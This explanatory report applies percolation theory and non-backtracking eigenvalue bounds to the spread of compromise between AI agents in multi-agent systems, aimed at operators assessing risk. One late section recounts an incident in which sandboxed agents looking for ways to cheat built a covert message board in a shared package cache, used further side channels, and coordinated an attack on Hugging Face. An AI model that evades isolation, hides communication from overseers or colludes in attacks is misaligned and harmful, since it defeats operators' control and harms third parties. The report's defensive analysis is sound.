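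The eigenvalue λ_B stays 0 however many workers the star has. With 20,000 workers, a compromised orchestrator still reaches half of them. As workers are added, the star has a giant component, by the usual definition, at every p above 0. Hamilton and Pryadko (2015), in *Algebraic bounds for heterogeneous site percolation on directed and undirected graphs*, state that the bound "misses the mark entirely" for finite trees, which include stars.

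A chain of agents has a λ_B of 0. If ten agents pass work along a chain and p is 0.9, a compromised agent at one end leads to 6.5 compromised agents on average. Linking the last agent to the first turns the chain into a ring, which raises λ_B to 1 and the average to 8.9.

A hierarchy can produce more growth that λ_B does not reflect. Suppose an orchestrator directs ten managers, each manager directs ten team leaders, and each team leader directs ten workers, 1,111 agents in total. At p = 0.3, a compromised orchestrator leads on average to 3 compromised managers, 9 team leaders and 27 workers, tripling at each level until the hierarchy ends. An infinite hierarchy of this kind has a threshold of 0.1, but every finite piece of it has λ_B = 0.

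One-way links have the same effect if no route leads back to its starting agent. An example is a 12-agent pipeline in which a planner writes to five researchers, each researcher writes to all five writers, and each writer writes to the same editor. No walk has more than three links, so λ_B is again 0. At p = 0.5, a compromised planner leads to 8.2 compromised agents on average.

The eigenvalue fails in these cases because it measures growth over very long walks, while the damage happens over short ones. Hamilton and Pryadko note that the expected number of walks can grow for many steps before it starts to shrink. They also construct a family of one-way graphs in which this matters however large the graph is. Each graph is a sequence of rings. Links run round each ring, forward to the next ring, and from the last ring back to the first. In half of the rings, every node has two links to the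 next ring, and in the other half only one. The eigenvalue is 2.41, which gives a bound of 0.41. In simulations that kept or deleted nodes instead of links, large cascades appeared from p = 0.35, close to 1/3, the value for the denser half alone. Very long walks must pass through both halves, so the eigenvalue averages over them, but a cascade can become large within the denser half. So 1/λ_B is not always a lower bound on the threshold in one-way graphs.

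### Guarantees that hold at finite size

The leading eigenvector of B shows when the eigenvalue can be trusted for a particular graph. Let g be the ratio of its largest entry to its smallest, and let d be the number of links the seed has. Adapted from nodes to links, a theorem by Hamilton and Pryadko gives, for pλ_B below 1,

expected reach ≤ 1 + pdg / (1 − pλ_B).

The proof replaces a vector of ones, which counts every walk once, with the eigenvector divided by its smallest entry. No entry becomes smaller, so the result is still an upper bound, and each multiplication by B multiplies the vector by λ_B. If all agents have the same number of links, g is 1 and the formula is useful. In a star, the ratio g is not finite, so the formula gives no bound. One agent with a single link can have the same effect, even in an otherwise well-connected system.

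For two-way links, the adjacency eigenvalue gives a guarantee without this weakness. If pλ_A is below 1, the expected reach from any seed is at most

√n / (1 − pλ_A),

where n is the number of agents. In the star with 20 workers, λ_A is 4.47. At p = 0.1 the ceiling is 8.3 agents, and a compromised orchestrator actually leads to 3. So although 1/λ_A is a poorer estimate of the threshold in large sparse graphs, λ_A can still limit the damage in a star, where λ_B gives no information. The guarantee is worth more in a large system. With pλ_A = 0.5, it allows up to 10 compromised agents out of 25, or 200 out of 10,000.

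On every finite graph, λ_B limits the number of loops in the percolated graph. When pλ_B is below 1, the expected number of loops of kept links through any given link is at most 1/(1 − pλ_B). Based on a related result, Hamilton and Pryadko (2015) conjecture in *Spectral bounds for percolation on directed and undirected graphs* that any very large cluster below the bound must be fragile and easy to split into two or more large pieces. The star fits this description, since removing the orchestrator leaves only isolated workers.

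### Below the threshold, but not small

A system can satisfy the threshold condition and still lose many of its agents. Suppose every agent has four randomly chosen neighbours and p is 0.3. Then λ_B is 3 and R is 0.9, so a giant cascade is impossible. The seed compromises 1.2 neighbours on average, and each of them leads to an expected 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 compromised agents, including itself. The expected total is therefore 1 + 1.2 × 10 = 13. For a random graph with any mix of degrees, Russo gives the expected total as 1 + p × (mean degree) / (1 − p × (mean excess degree)), where the mean degree is 4 and the mean excess degree is 3 in this example.

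The number of non-backtracking walks from a seed is the same in every graph where all agents have four neighbours, so the average number of compromised agents is at most 13 at any system size. That is 0.13% of a system with 10,000 agents, which hardly matters, but 43% of a system with 30. The actual average for 30 agents will be somewhat lower because more of the spread returns to agents that are already compromised, but being subcritical would still be a poor reason to leave such a system unprotected.

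Single cascades vary widely around the average. About 24% of seeds compromise no other agent, since all four attempts fail with probability 0.7⁴. In a very large graph, the standard deviation of the cascade size is 29 agents, more than twice the mean. An average of 13 also implies that the chance of reaching at least m agents is at most 13/m. That limit is 1.3% for reaching 1,000 of 10,000 agents, but 87% for reaching 15 of 30, which is too high to be reassuring.

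The ceiling also rises quickly with p, from 5 agents at p = 0.25 to 13 at p = 0.30 and 33 at p = 0.32. An operator's estimate of p from 50 independent test messages would have a standard error of about 0.065, which is too large to distinguish these three values.

### When a small core sets the eigenvalue

The opposite mistake is possible in a large system, as with the dense group of ten in the previous section. If twelve agents all talk to one another, λ_B is at least 10 for any system that contains them. In a sparse system of 1,200 agents, those twelve are 1% of the total, but they keep the bound at 0.1 or lower, however few links the others have.

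The leading eigenvector has most of its weight in one small, dense part of the graph, which is called localisation. Timár and Dorogovtsev found in *Localization of nonbacktracking centrality on dense subgraphs of sparse networks* (2022) that this weight falls off exponentially with distance from the dense part, at a rate that does not depend on the structure of the surrounding network.

Suppose the other agents are linked at random with a mean degree of 4, so their threshold is about 0.25. At p = 0.15, content can spread through much of the group of 12. Even if all 12 are compromised and each has four links to the outside, they directly compromise only about 7 outside agents. Each of those leads to an average of 2.5 compromised agents, counting itself. The total, including the original 12, is about 30 agents, or 2.5% of the system. The low bound therefore correctly indicates a danger to the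 group, but we can infer little from it about the danger to the other agents.

An operator can detect localisation with the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of a vector's entries divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1/12, or 0.083, for a vector spread evenly over 12 agents and 0.0008 for one spread evenly over 1,200. Martin and colleagues use this ratio to pick the spread-out eigenvector for their estimate of the wider network's threshold.

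The table compares this estimate with 1/λ_B and with simulations. The last column gives a range because the transition was located in three ways: by the peaks in the variability of the largest component, the size of the second-largest component, and the average size of all components except the largest.

| Network | 1/λ_B | Estimate from a spread-out eigenvector | Simulated transition |
|---|---|---|---|
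| 5,000 sparsely linked nodes and one core of 25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25–0.26 |
| 5,000 sparsely linked nodes and five cores of 12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Co-authors in high-energy physics theory | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Co-authors in general relativity | 0.02 | 0.10 or 0.12 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Gnutella file-sharing network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.11 |

On the two generated networks, the new estimate is almost exactly right. With five cores, it uses the sixth eigenvalue, because each core contributes one large eigenvalue. The co-author networks have a similar structure, since a paper with many authors links them all to one another, much as a shared channel links agents. The new estimate is better there too, but choosing which eigenvalue to use takes judgement. For the general relativity network, either the 14th or the 19th is defensible.

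For the Gnutella network, the new estimate lies above all three simulated values, which is a reason not to use it as a safety limit. Those values also differ by a factor of two, so the network's actual threshold is unclear. The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments suggest. The proof by Martin and colleagues requires a mean degree above 81 outside the core, but their generated networks had a mean degree of 4. In some networks, the relevant eigenvalue may also merge with another into a complex pair, and the method would then miss it.

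In a small system, we may not need to consider eigenvalues other than the leading one. Losing the same 12 agents would remove 40% of a 30-agent system.

### Estimating the reach directly

For a small system, the expected reach from a particular seed is usually more useful than a threshold. *Nonbacktracking Bounds on the Influence in Independent Cascade Models* (Abbe, Kulkarni and Lee, 2017) gives upper and lower bounds on this reach. Both apply to any finite graph under the independent cascade model, including graphs with one-way links and a different p on each link.

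The upper bound builds on the walk count. For each path length, the algorithm calculates a number at least as large as the chance that content reaches an agent over a path of exactly that length. The agent passes this number to each neighbour, multiplied by p and leaving out the part that came from that neighbour. When an agent receives several contributions, the algorithm multiplies their chances of failure instead of adding their chances of success, so two contributions of 0.5 combine to give 0.75 rather than 1.

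Multiplying the chances of failure keeps the upper bound valid because routes that share links tend to fail together, as in the previous section's argument about loops. The general result is the FKG inequality.

For the lower bound, the algorithm orders the agents by distance from the seed and deletes every link that points backwards in that order. The remaining graph has no cycles, and content can only move forward through it. The algorithm then combines the contributions at each agent using a rule that never overstates the chance of compromise.

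Applied to the examples above, the two algorithms give the following results. All figures count the seed.

| System and seed | p | pλ_B | Lower bound | Exact expected reach | Upper bound | Ceiling from the walk count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star of 21, orchestrator | 0.5 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Star of 21, a worker | 0.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Chain of 10, agent at one end | 0.9 | 0 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 6.51 |
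| Ring of 10, any agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.84 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 19 |
| Pipeline of 12, planner | 0.5 | 0 | 5.66 | 8.19 | 8.22 | 12.9 |
| Four agents, all linked | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.09 | 3.59 | 3.70 | infinite |

All the methods are exact on the star and the chain, because a tree has only one path between any two agents. The eigenvalue comes from the same walks but discards this information. In the pipeline, the simple walk count exceeds the number of agents because it counts an agent once for every route that reaches it. The upper bound is only 0.03 too high. It also remains useful for the four linked agents, where pλ_B is above 1.

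In their main comparison, Abbe and colleagues tested their bounds against a million simulated cascades per setting, on generated networks of up to 1,000 nodes. On random graphs and graphs with three links per node, their upper bound was closer to the simulation results than an earlier spectral bound, and on scale-free graphs it was about as close. Calculating the effect of short paths exactly can tighten the upper bound further, but the computation required may grow exponentially in dense networks.

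Later work has focused on estimating the risk to each agent. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (Požar and Krész, 2026) notes that two cascades can have the same expected reach even if one puts many nodes at moderate risk and the other puts a few at high risk. It matters to an operator whether the high-risk agents can deploy code or make payments.

Their method uses message passing like that of the previous section, but starts from chosen seeds and tracks more of each route. Ordinary message passing tracks one previous agent, which stops content from going straight back to the agent it came from. The second-order version tracks two, which also stops content from going round a triangle and helping to compromise its own source. Požar and Krész prove that the estimate for every agent is an upper bound on its true risk, and that tracking more agents never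 makes the estimate worse. For the four linked agents at p = 0.6, the exact reach is 3.59. If the calculation runs until the values settle, the estimate is 3.67 with one agent tracked and 3.63 with two.

In tests on seven real networks with between 7,000 and 82,000 nodes, the second-order version had a median error of 0.007 in the nodes' probabilities, compared with 0.009 for the ordinary version. It took about 0.6 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for simulation. The largest gain on generated networks was a 24% reduction in error on small-world graphs, which contain many triangles. The method may be less accurate for a single compromised agent than in these tests, which started with at least 1% of all nodes as seeds. The median error at 1% was more than four times as high as at 20%, partly because seeds count as nodes with no error.

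Požar and Krész left the upper bound of Abbe and colleagues out of their comparison because it was too slow for networks of this size. Speed matters much less for a team of agents. Calculating the exact reach is #P-hard in general, so no known method keeps the running time manageable as graphs grow, but simulation is simple and takes little compute. The simulation flips a coin for each link to decide whether to keep it, finds the agents connected to the seed by kept links, and repeats.

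With 10,000 runs, the standard error of each agent's probability is at most 0.005. For 30 agents with four neighbours each, this takes 600,000 coin flips, and the standard error of the average reach is at most 0.15 agents. The same runs also show how often a cascade reaches half of the system, which an operator cannot learn from the eigenvalue or the expected reach. The links in a simulation do not have to be independent, since one coin flip can decide several of them.

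## How is the estimate computed for a system of agents?

An operator needs a list of the links between agents and a transmission probability p for each link. The operator uses these to build the link-to-link matrix J, which is the non-backtracking matrix B with each 1 replaced by the p of the second link in the pair. The leading eigenvalue of J is the branching ratio R, which equals pλ_B if every link has the same p.

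### From channels to links

A message creates a link in one direction, while a file that two agents both edit creates a link in each direction. Delegating a task also creates two links, one from the planner to the agent that does the task and one back to the planner when the agent reports its result. These two links may have very different values of p, since an agent may be more likely to follow its planner's instructions than the planner is to accept the agent's report.

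Message logs alone can miss most of the links. In a collection of changes that coding agents submitted to public repositories, Russo counted 4,674 messages that agents posted on changes they had not written, and 42,600 pairs of changes that were open at the same time and modified the same file. The message count is a lower bound, because some agents post through an engineer's account.

If two agents share several channels, the chances combine in the same way as those for repeated messages over one link. If the chances are independent, 0.3 by message and 0.1 by shared file, then p for the link is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37.

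It is safer to represent shared memory as direct links from writers to readers than as a separate node. Twelve agents that all read and write one notebook then have 132 directed links between them, and λ_B is 10. If the operator instead draws the notebook as a thirteenth node, the graph becomes a star and λ_B drops to 0, for the reason given in the previous section.

### A worked example

This example uses a team with a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The probabilities below are invented. Each p is again the product of the chances of exposure, adoption and failure to detect.

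| Link | Channel | Exposure | Adoption | Failure to detect | p | Links that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner → coder | Delegated task | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Coder → tester, coder → reviewer |
| Planner → tester | Delegated task | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Tester → coder, tester → reviewer |
| Coder → tester | Shared files | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Tester → reviewer |
| Tester → coder | Shared files | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Coder → reviewer |
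| Coder → reviewer | Message | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Reviewer → planner |
| Tester → reviewer | Message | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Reviewer → planner |
| Reviewer → planner | Memory file | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Planner → coder, planner → tester |

J has seven rows and seven columns. The row for planner → coder, for example, contains 0.30 under coder → tester, 0.40 under coder → reviewer and zeros elsewhere. A few lines of Python build the matrix and return R:

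```python
import numpy as np

def branching_ratio(p):        # p[(i, j)] = chance that i compromises j
    links = list(p)
    J = np.array([[p[b] if a[1] == b[0] and a[0] != b[1] else 0.0
                   for b in links] for a in links])
    return max(abs(np.linalg.eigvals(J)))
```

For this team, R is 0.70. We can check this by hand because every loop passes through the link from reviewer to planner. Two loops have three links each, and the probabilities along each loop multiply to 0.12. Two others have four links each, and their probabilities multiply to 0.036. The leading eigenvalue λ satisfies 0.24/λ³ + 0.072/λ⁴ = 1, which gives λ = 0.70.

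Multiplying every p by the same factor multiplies R by that factor, so all seven probabilities could rise by about 43% before R reached 1. To find out how many of the four agents are likely to be compromised, the operator can run the coin-flip simulation from the previous section with the same seven probabilities.

Large systems need a different method, power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until the growth per step settles. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2018), in *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks*, used it on the smaller matrix M to find λ_B for networks of up to ten million nodes. With one-way links, the growth per step can oscillate, for instance if all loops have the same length. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix prevents this, and subtracting 1 from the result gives the original eigenvalue.

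### Systems with one-way links only

If no two agents write to each other, content can never return directly to the agent it just came from, so J needs no extra zeros to exclude such steps. J is then the product XY, where X records the agent at which each link ends and Y records the links that start at each agent, with their values of p. The reverse product, YX, is the weighted adjacency matrix, which has one row per agent and the p of each link as its entries. XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so an operator can use the smaller matrix. For 1,000 agents with 20 outgoing links each, the adjacency matrix has 1,000 rows, while J has 20,000.

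Lin and colleagues credit the unweighted version of this result to earlier work by Pakoński and co-authors. Hamilton and Pryadko add that in a graph where every node can reach every other, the leading eigenvalues of the adjacency and non-backtracking matrices are equal only if there are no two-way links. In the example team, the coder and tester write to each other, and the weighted adjacency matrix gives 0.74 while the non-backtracking matrix gives 0.70. If the tester stops writing to the coder, both matrices give 0.67.

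Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2007), in *Weighted percolation on directed networks*, proposed the corresponding threshold for one-way networks: a giant component appears when the leading eigenvalue of the weighted adjacency matrix reaches 1. Their derivation is a heuristic for locally tree-like networks, and Hamilton and Pryadko built the sequence of rings described in the previous section to show that the threshold does not hold in general. Reversing all the links by mistake leaves the eigenvalue unchanged but changes the expected reach from a given seed, so the mistake can go unnoticed in R and still make a simulation's results wrong.

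### Estimating p

A system's records usually contain its structure, but they don't contain p. Russo tried to measure p in a pilot that replayed recorded changes. For each of twenty pairs of changes that had shared a file, Russo planted a fault in the code that the first change had touched, applied the second change, and ran the repository's own tests to see whether they caught the fault.

None of the twenty pairs produced a measurement. Three could not be reconstructed, three more failed when the two changes were combined, and seven had no place to insert any of the planned kinds of fault. In the remaining seven, the second change conflicted with the fault, the tests were already failing, or there were no tests to run. A deeper flaw in the design was that a replayed change is fixed and cannot respond to the fault, whereas a live agent might alter its own work to fit.

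Russo proposes instead to give a live agent a task that depends on faulty code already merged in another change. After the agent finishes, the experimenter repairs the original fault and runs hidden tests on the agent's own work. If the tests still fail, the agent has adopted the fault. This measures adoption given exposure, and the other two factors need separate estimates. Russo calculates that 120 trials would have about a 97% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 5% to 20%.

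An operator will probably test a sample of links and apply the average to the rest. As noted earlier, the average is enough if p varies at random from link to link, because the expected number of transmissions along a path is then the product of the averages. (A common shock that raises many values of p at once breaks this rule, as the next section shows.)

The average misleads if p depends on how well connected an agent is. For a large random graph with given degrees, Russo derives

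R = p̄κ + Cov(p, k).

Here p̄ is the average of p over links, κ is the mean excess degree, and Cov(p, k) is the covariance over links between p and k, the number of neighbours of the agent the link enters.

Suppose three quarters of the agents have three neighbours and the rest have nine. A link is then equally likely to lead to either kind, and κ is 5. If p is 0.2 for every link, R is 1.0. If p is 0.1 for links into the agents with three neighbours and 0.3 for links into those with nine, the average over links is still 0.2, but R rises to 1.3. If the two values are swapped, R falls to 0.7.

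The estimate also depends on how the operator samples. In the case where R is 1.3, someone who picks agents at random, instead of links, and measures how easily each one is compromised would find an average p of 0.15. Multiplying that by κ gives 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the system is safe. In agent systems, p could rise or fall with degree. Orchestrators may run on stronger models that resist the content, or they may have instructions to trust whatever their workers report. If the operator has a separate estimate for every link, J accounts for these differences and the formula is unnecessary.

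Some agents may resist the content completely, perhaps because they run on a different model. *A network-specific approach to percolation in networks with bidirectional links* (2011) handles the equivalent case by multiplying each link's probability by the chance that the receiving node is present. If 40% of agents, chosen at random, are immune, a p of 0.3 among the others becomes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

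### Does adding links raise R?

The answer depends on how p changes when an agent gains a neighbour. If every agent posts to a channel that all its neighbours read in full, a new reader doesn't reduce what the others receive, so p per link stays the same. If an agent can send only a limited number of messages, a new recipient leaves fewer for each of the others, so p per link falls.

The table compares the two cases for a large random graph in which every agent has k neighbours. The sender budget of 1.2 is the average number of agents that a compromised agent would compromise if all its neighbours were still clean.

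| k | R with p fixed at 0.3 | p with a sender budget of 1.2 | R with a sender budget of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 0.04 | 1.16 |

Going from four neighbours to five moves the system from below the threshold to well above it if p is fixed. If the budget is fixed instead, the same step only raises R from 0.9 to 0.96, because R = 1.2(k − 1)/k, which approaches but never reaches 1.2 as k grows.

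Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove a related theorem in which the number of neighbours has no effect. Their factor is the leading eigenvalue of a weighted adjacency matrix. They divide each sender's budget equally among its recipients, so if every agent has at least one recipient, each column of the matrix sums to the budget and the leading eigenvalue equals the budget. Their factor would therefore be 1.2 in every row of the table.

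The two results differ because of the link back to the sender. A compromised agent with k neighbours uses 1/k of its budget on the agent that compromised it. If compromise is permanent, that share is wasted, and the waste is large when the agent has few neighbours. If links are one-way, nothing goes back to the sender and R is exactly 1.2.

A sender budget b below 1 also limits the expected number of compromised agents in a system of any finite size, which the eigenvalue alone does not. Each compromised agent compromises at most b others on average, so the expected total, counting the seed, is at most 1/(1 − b). For b = 0.8 that limit is five agents, whether the graph is a star, a pipeline or a full mesh.

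Above that level, the graph still affects finite cascades. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with 8 to 30 neighbours each and counted a cascade as an outbreak if it reached at least seven agents. With a fixed budget and a constant factor of 1.2, the chance of an outbreak still ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of neighbours. With a fixed p per link, at the same adoption probability, the chance rose from 27% at 16 neighbours to 58% at 30.

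They also ran six instances of grok-4.3 in a ring, with four neighbours each, and with every agent linked to all the others. A false claim placed in one agent compromised, on average, 0.67 of its two neighbours in the ring, 1.33 of four in the second graph, and 1.67 of five in the third. In all three graphs, a third of the neighbours exposed to the claim adopted it, so p per link stayed the same as links were added.

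This confirms that the protocol works as designed, but it is weak evidence about how agents behave when left to themselves. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and for the false report, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. Two of the six source scores were low enough to favour the false report. Agents with those scores always accepted it and the others never did, so going from four neighbours to five did not increase the false report's final reach in the runs that continued to the end.

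Developers add links because agents that compare answers can make fewer mistakes. In the benchmark that Niu and colleagues use, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours', and each answer is independently right 65% of the time. An agent then needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If p is 0.04 per link, their factor stays below 1 for up to 24 neighbours, so graphs with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meet both requirements. If p is 0.08, the factor is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, and no graph meets both. This assumes that answers are independent, but agents built on the same model are likely to share mistakes, so extra links may help less.

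### When a cleaned agent can be compromised again

Everything so far assumes that compromise is permanent, as it can be when an agent's memory file is poisoned. But an agent may recover when an operator restarts it or clears its context, and a neighbour that it compromised earlier can then compromise it again.

Suppose two agents are linked, and a compromised agent tries once to compromise the other, succeeds with probability 0.9, and is then cleaned. If cleaned agents are immune, an average of 1.9 agents are compromised, including the first. If they can be compromised again, the content can pass back and forth, and the average number of compromises is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The non-backtracking matrix does not count these returns.

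In a star, the effect can be very large. Suppose an orchestrator and its workers follow the same rule, with p = 0.3. With 20 workers, the chance that at least one of them compromises the orchestrator again is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or 85%, and the orchestrator is compromised 6.6 times on average. With 100 workers, the average is about 12,500 times. λ_B is 0 in both stars, so an estimate based on it misses this risk. λ_A is the square root of the number of workers, 4.5 and 10, so pλ_A is 1.3 and 3.0, both above the threshold of 1.

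Epidemiologists' standard model of recurrent disease is the susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model, in which people recover and can catch the disease again. Shrestha and co-authors applied non-backtracking message passing to SIS and treated reinfection between neighbours as an artefact to remove. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras later showed that removing it gives the wrong threshold. The SIS threshold is a ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate. It is at least 1/λ_A, but it can be above or below 1/λ_B.

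Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's clearest test used random networks in which a few nodes have very many links. In one family, λ_B levelled off as the networks grew, so 1/λ_B predicted a fixed threshold. The simulated threshold kept falling, as 1/λ_A predicted, because the largest hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another and spreading the disease to the rest of the network. When they changed the rules so that a node could not reinfect the neighbour that had infected it until a third node had infected it, the disease always died out in the networks with the less extreme hubs, even at high infection rates. The two eigenvalues were nearly equal on most of the 109 real networks, and they predicted the simulated thresholds about equally well.

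*Space-time message passing for endemic diseases* (Mann and Dobson, 2026) explains why ordinary message passing fails here even on a tree, where it is exact for permanent infection. The method works only if a single route connects any two states that it treats as independent. If node i infects j and j later infects i, the history contains a loop in time even though the graph has no loops, because the state of i now depends on its own past both directly and through j.

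To remedy this, they calculate all the histories exactly within a small region around a link and summarise everything outside it with one number for each direction of each link. The threshold estimate improves as the region grows, but the amount of computation rises steeply. If each node has three neighbours and infection lasts two steps, the calculation covers 9 possible states for a region of two nodes, 729 for six and about 4.8 million for fourteen. For larger regions, they simulate instead.

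The non-backtracking matrix can still be used for recurrent spread if a proof accounts for influence returning to the agent it just came from. *Analysis of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic dynamics in networks via the non-backtracking matrix* (2019) derives a lower bound on the SIS threshold that is always higher than 1/λ_A, and therefore tighter.

In practice, the estimate for agents uses J if compromise lasts and the weighted adjacency matrix if agents are cleaned but not made immune. In the second case, p is the chance of passing the content on during one spell of compromise. Xie and colleagues instead model rounds, in which a compromised agent tries every neighbour and recovers with probability δ. A small error then grows at first when pλ_A exceeds δ. In the four team layouts to which they fitted this model, δ was at most 0.025. When recovery is that rare, repeated attempts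 spread the content through almost any graph that contains a loop, so the inequality hardly distinguishes one design from another.

An operator who does not know which case applies can use the adjacency matrix, since λ_A is never below λ_B, though this gives a stricter limit on p.

### Pull requests by coding agents

Russo did the structural half of this calculation on a large scale. The nodes are pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository), and two are linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. A fault in one can then enter the other, for example when an agent updates its working copy and adjusts its code to match a mistake.

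The data cover 33,105 pull requests that coding agents submitted to 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. For each repository, Russo calculated a reference threshold, 1/κ. If the transmission probability is above this threshold, a fault would keep spreading in a large random graph with the same degrees.

| Repositories | Number | Median reference threshold |
|---|---|---|
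| All with a defined threshold | 472 | 56% |
| With at least 30 pull requests | 127 | 19% |
| With at least 100 pull requests | 29 | 7.5% |
| The one with the most overlap | 1 | 0.35% |

The other 2,259 repositories have no threshold, mostly because no two of their pull requests overlapped. The typical repository therefore looks safe, but most of the work is in other repositories. Thirteen repositories have thresholds below 5%, and they contain 14,080 pull requests, or 42.5% of the total. A fault that crossed one link in twenty would keep spreading through their reference graphs. A single company's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the pull requests in those thirteen, so the finding largely reflects how people use that product.

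The average number of links does not show this. Across the whole collection, a pull request overlaps with 2.6 others on average, but one reached by following a link overlaps with about 108 further pull requests.

These thresholds come from degrees alone, and Russo did not compute λ_B or J for the real repositories. A threshold based on degrees can be too low or too high. If one large change shares a file with each of nine small ones, κ is 4 and the reference threshold is 25%, although a fault in this star can never travel more than two links. In the previous section's example of a well-connected core among isolated pairs, κ is 0.5, which implies that no value of p is high enough for a cascade, but a cascade through the core needs only p above 0.5.

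The type of file also matters. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 96% of the overlap runs through documentation and files that configure automated testing, which may rarely transmit a fault. Counting only program code lowers κ there from 283 to 25. Ten of the thirteen repositories, with 41.2% of all pull requests, still have thresholds below 5% under this restriction. The study shows where faults would have many routes, but whether they take those routes is unknown because nobody has measured p on these links.

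### The order in which links are used

Russo's graphs also don't account for time. The best-connected pull request has 731 links, but no repository ever had more than 139 pull requests open at once, so most of those overlaps happened at different moments over seven months.

Suppose three pull requests modify the same file. A is open on days 0 to 2, B on days 1 to 4 and C on days 3 to 5, and each merges on its last day. The graph is the chain A–B–C. If p is 0.5, the expected reach from either end is 1.75.

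If faults travel only when an open change takes in merged code, a fault in A can reach B and then C, and its expected reach is indeed 1.75. Under the same rule, a fault in C reaches no other change, because A and B closed before C merged. If faults can also travel between two changes that are still open, a fault in C can reach B but not A, and its expected reach is 1.5. The expected reach therefore takes three different values on the same graph, depending on where the fault starts and how exposure happens.

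The natural correction is to let one link follow another in J only if it comes later in time. Russo does not derive a threshold for this version. If each link is used only once, an eigenvalue would not help, because no sequence of links could return to its first link and the leading eigenvalue would always be 0. An operator with timestamps would do better to simulate the spread, starting from the seed and processing the links in order. Time order matters less when agents exchange messages in repeated rounds, because each link is used again. For a live repository, Russo suggests calculating κ only for the changes that are currently open.

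### Links that nobody listed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into software through a specified vulnerability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated. A communication graph based on that design would have had no links, so J would have been empty and R would have been 0.

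METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. The agents could install software through a shared package repository, which kept a cache of recent requests. Some agents had impossible tasks and, while looking for ways to cheat, noticed other agents' requests in the cache. Using only the permissions needed to install a package, one began to leave messages by creating directories whose names contained the text.

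Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack.

A shared board also creates about the densest graph possible for a group. If all 1,200 agents had read everything, λ_B would have been 1,198 and the bound on p would have been below 0.1%. The real graph was sparser because no agent could have followed so many messages. One agent that assigned work to others had a large influence. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

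The incident does not provide an estimate of p, because many agents arrived at the board on their own, already looking for a way to cheat. They were closer to separate seeds than to victims of a single seed. The incident does show how much a list of intended channels can differ from the real graph. Russo recommends recording, for every connection, whether agents have permission to use it, whether they do use it, and whether they created or repurposed it. For the cache, permission to install packages was on record, but its use as a message board was not.

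Closing or monitoring one channel may not be enough, because the same agents also passed messages through the property fields of cache entries and through requests for discussion pages with made-up names. An earlier board that used such page requests had been active five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package repository, but some agents also shared files through outside services. Before trusting a low value of R, an operator should therefore list every resource that one agent can change and another can read, including caches, logs and package repositories that nobody intended for communication.

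## What happens when transmissions succeed or fail together?

The coin-flip model treats every attempt as independent. Among real agents, attempts can succeed or fail together for at least three reasons. Agents built on the same language model tend to share its weaknesses. An agent may send one message to all its neighbours, so either every copy carries the harmful content or none does. And an attacker can rewrite content that fails, or choose where to plant it. An operator who measures only the average p would miss these effects.

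### One weakness shared by every agent

Suppose that each agent in a large system has six randomly chosen neighbours, and that all the agents run on the same model. Then λ_B is 5 and the threshold is 0.2. A piece of harmful content has a 10% chance of working on the model. If it works, p is 0.9 on every link, and otherwise p is 0. The average p is therefore 0.09, and pλ_B is 0.45. Applying the bound to this average rules out a cascade and gives an expected reach of about two agents.

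One attempt in ten compromises almost everyone. When the content works, R is 4.5 and the message-passing equation becomes H = 0.1 + 0.9H⁵, which gives H ≈ 0.1. An agent escapes only if all six of its links fail, which happens about once in a million. With 10,000 agents, the average reach across all attempts is about 1,000.

The first calculation goes wrong on a path of three links. The content crosses all three with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, but multiplying the averages gives 0.09³ = 0.000729. This is a hundred times too low, and each further link adds another factor of ten to the error. Russo's rule that the average p is enough excludes this kind of common shock. The expected number of transmissions here grows by a factor of 4.5 at each step, although the average p implies that it shrinks by more than half. Over many steps, the growth rate depends only on the worst scenario, however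 rare it is.

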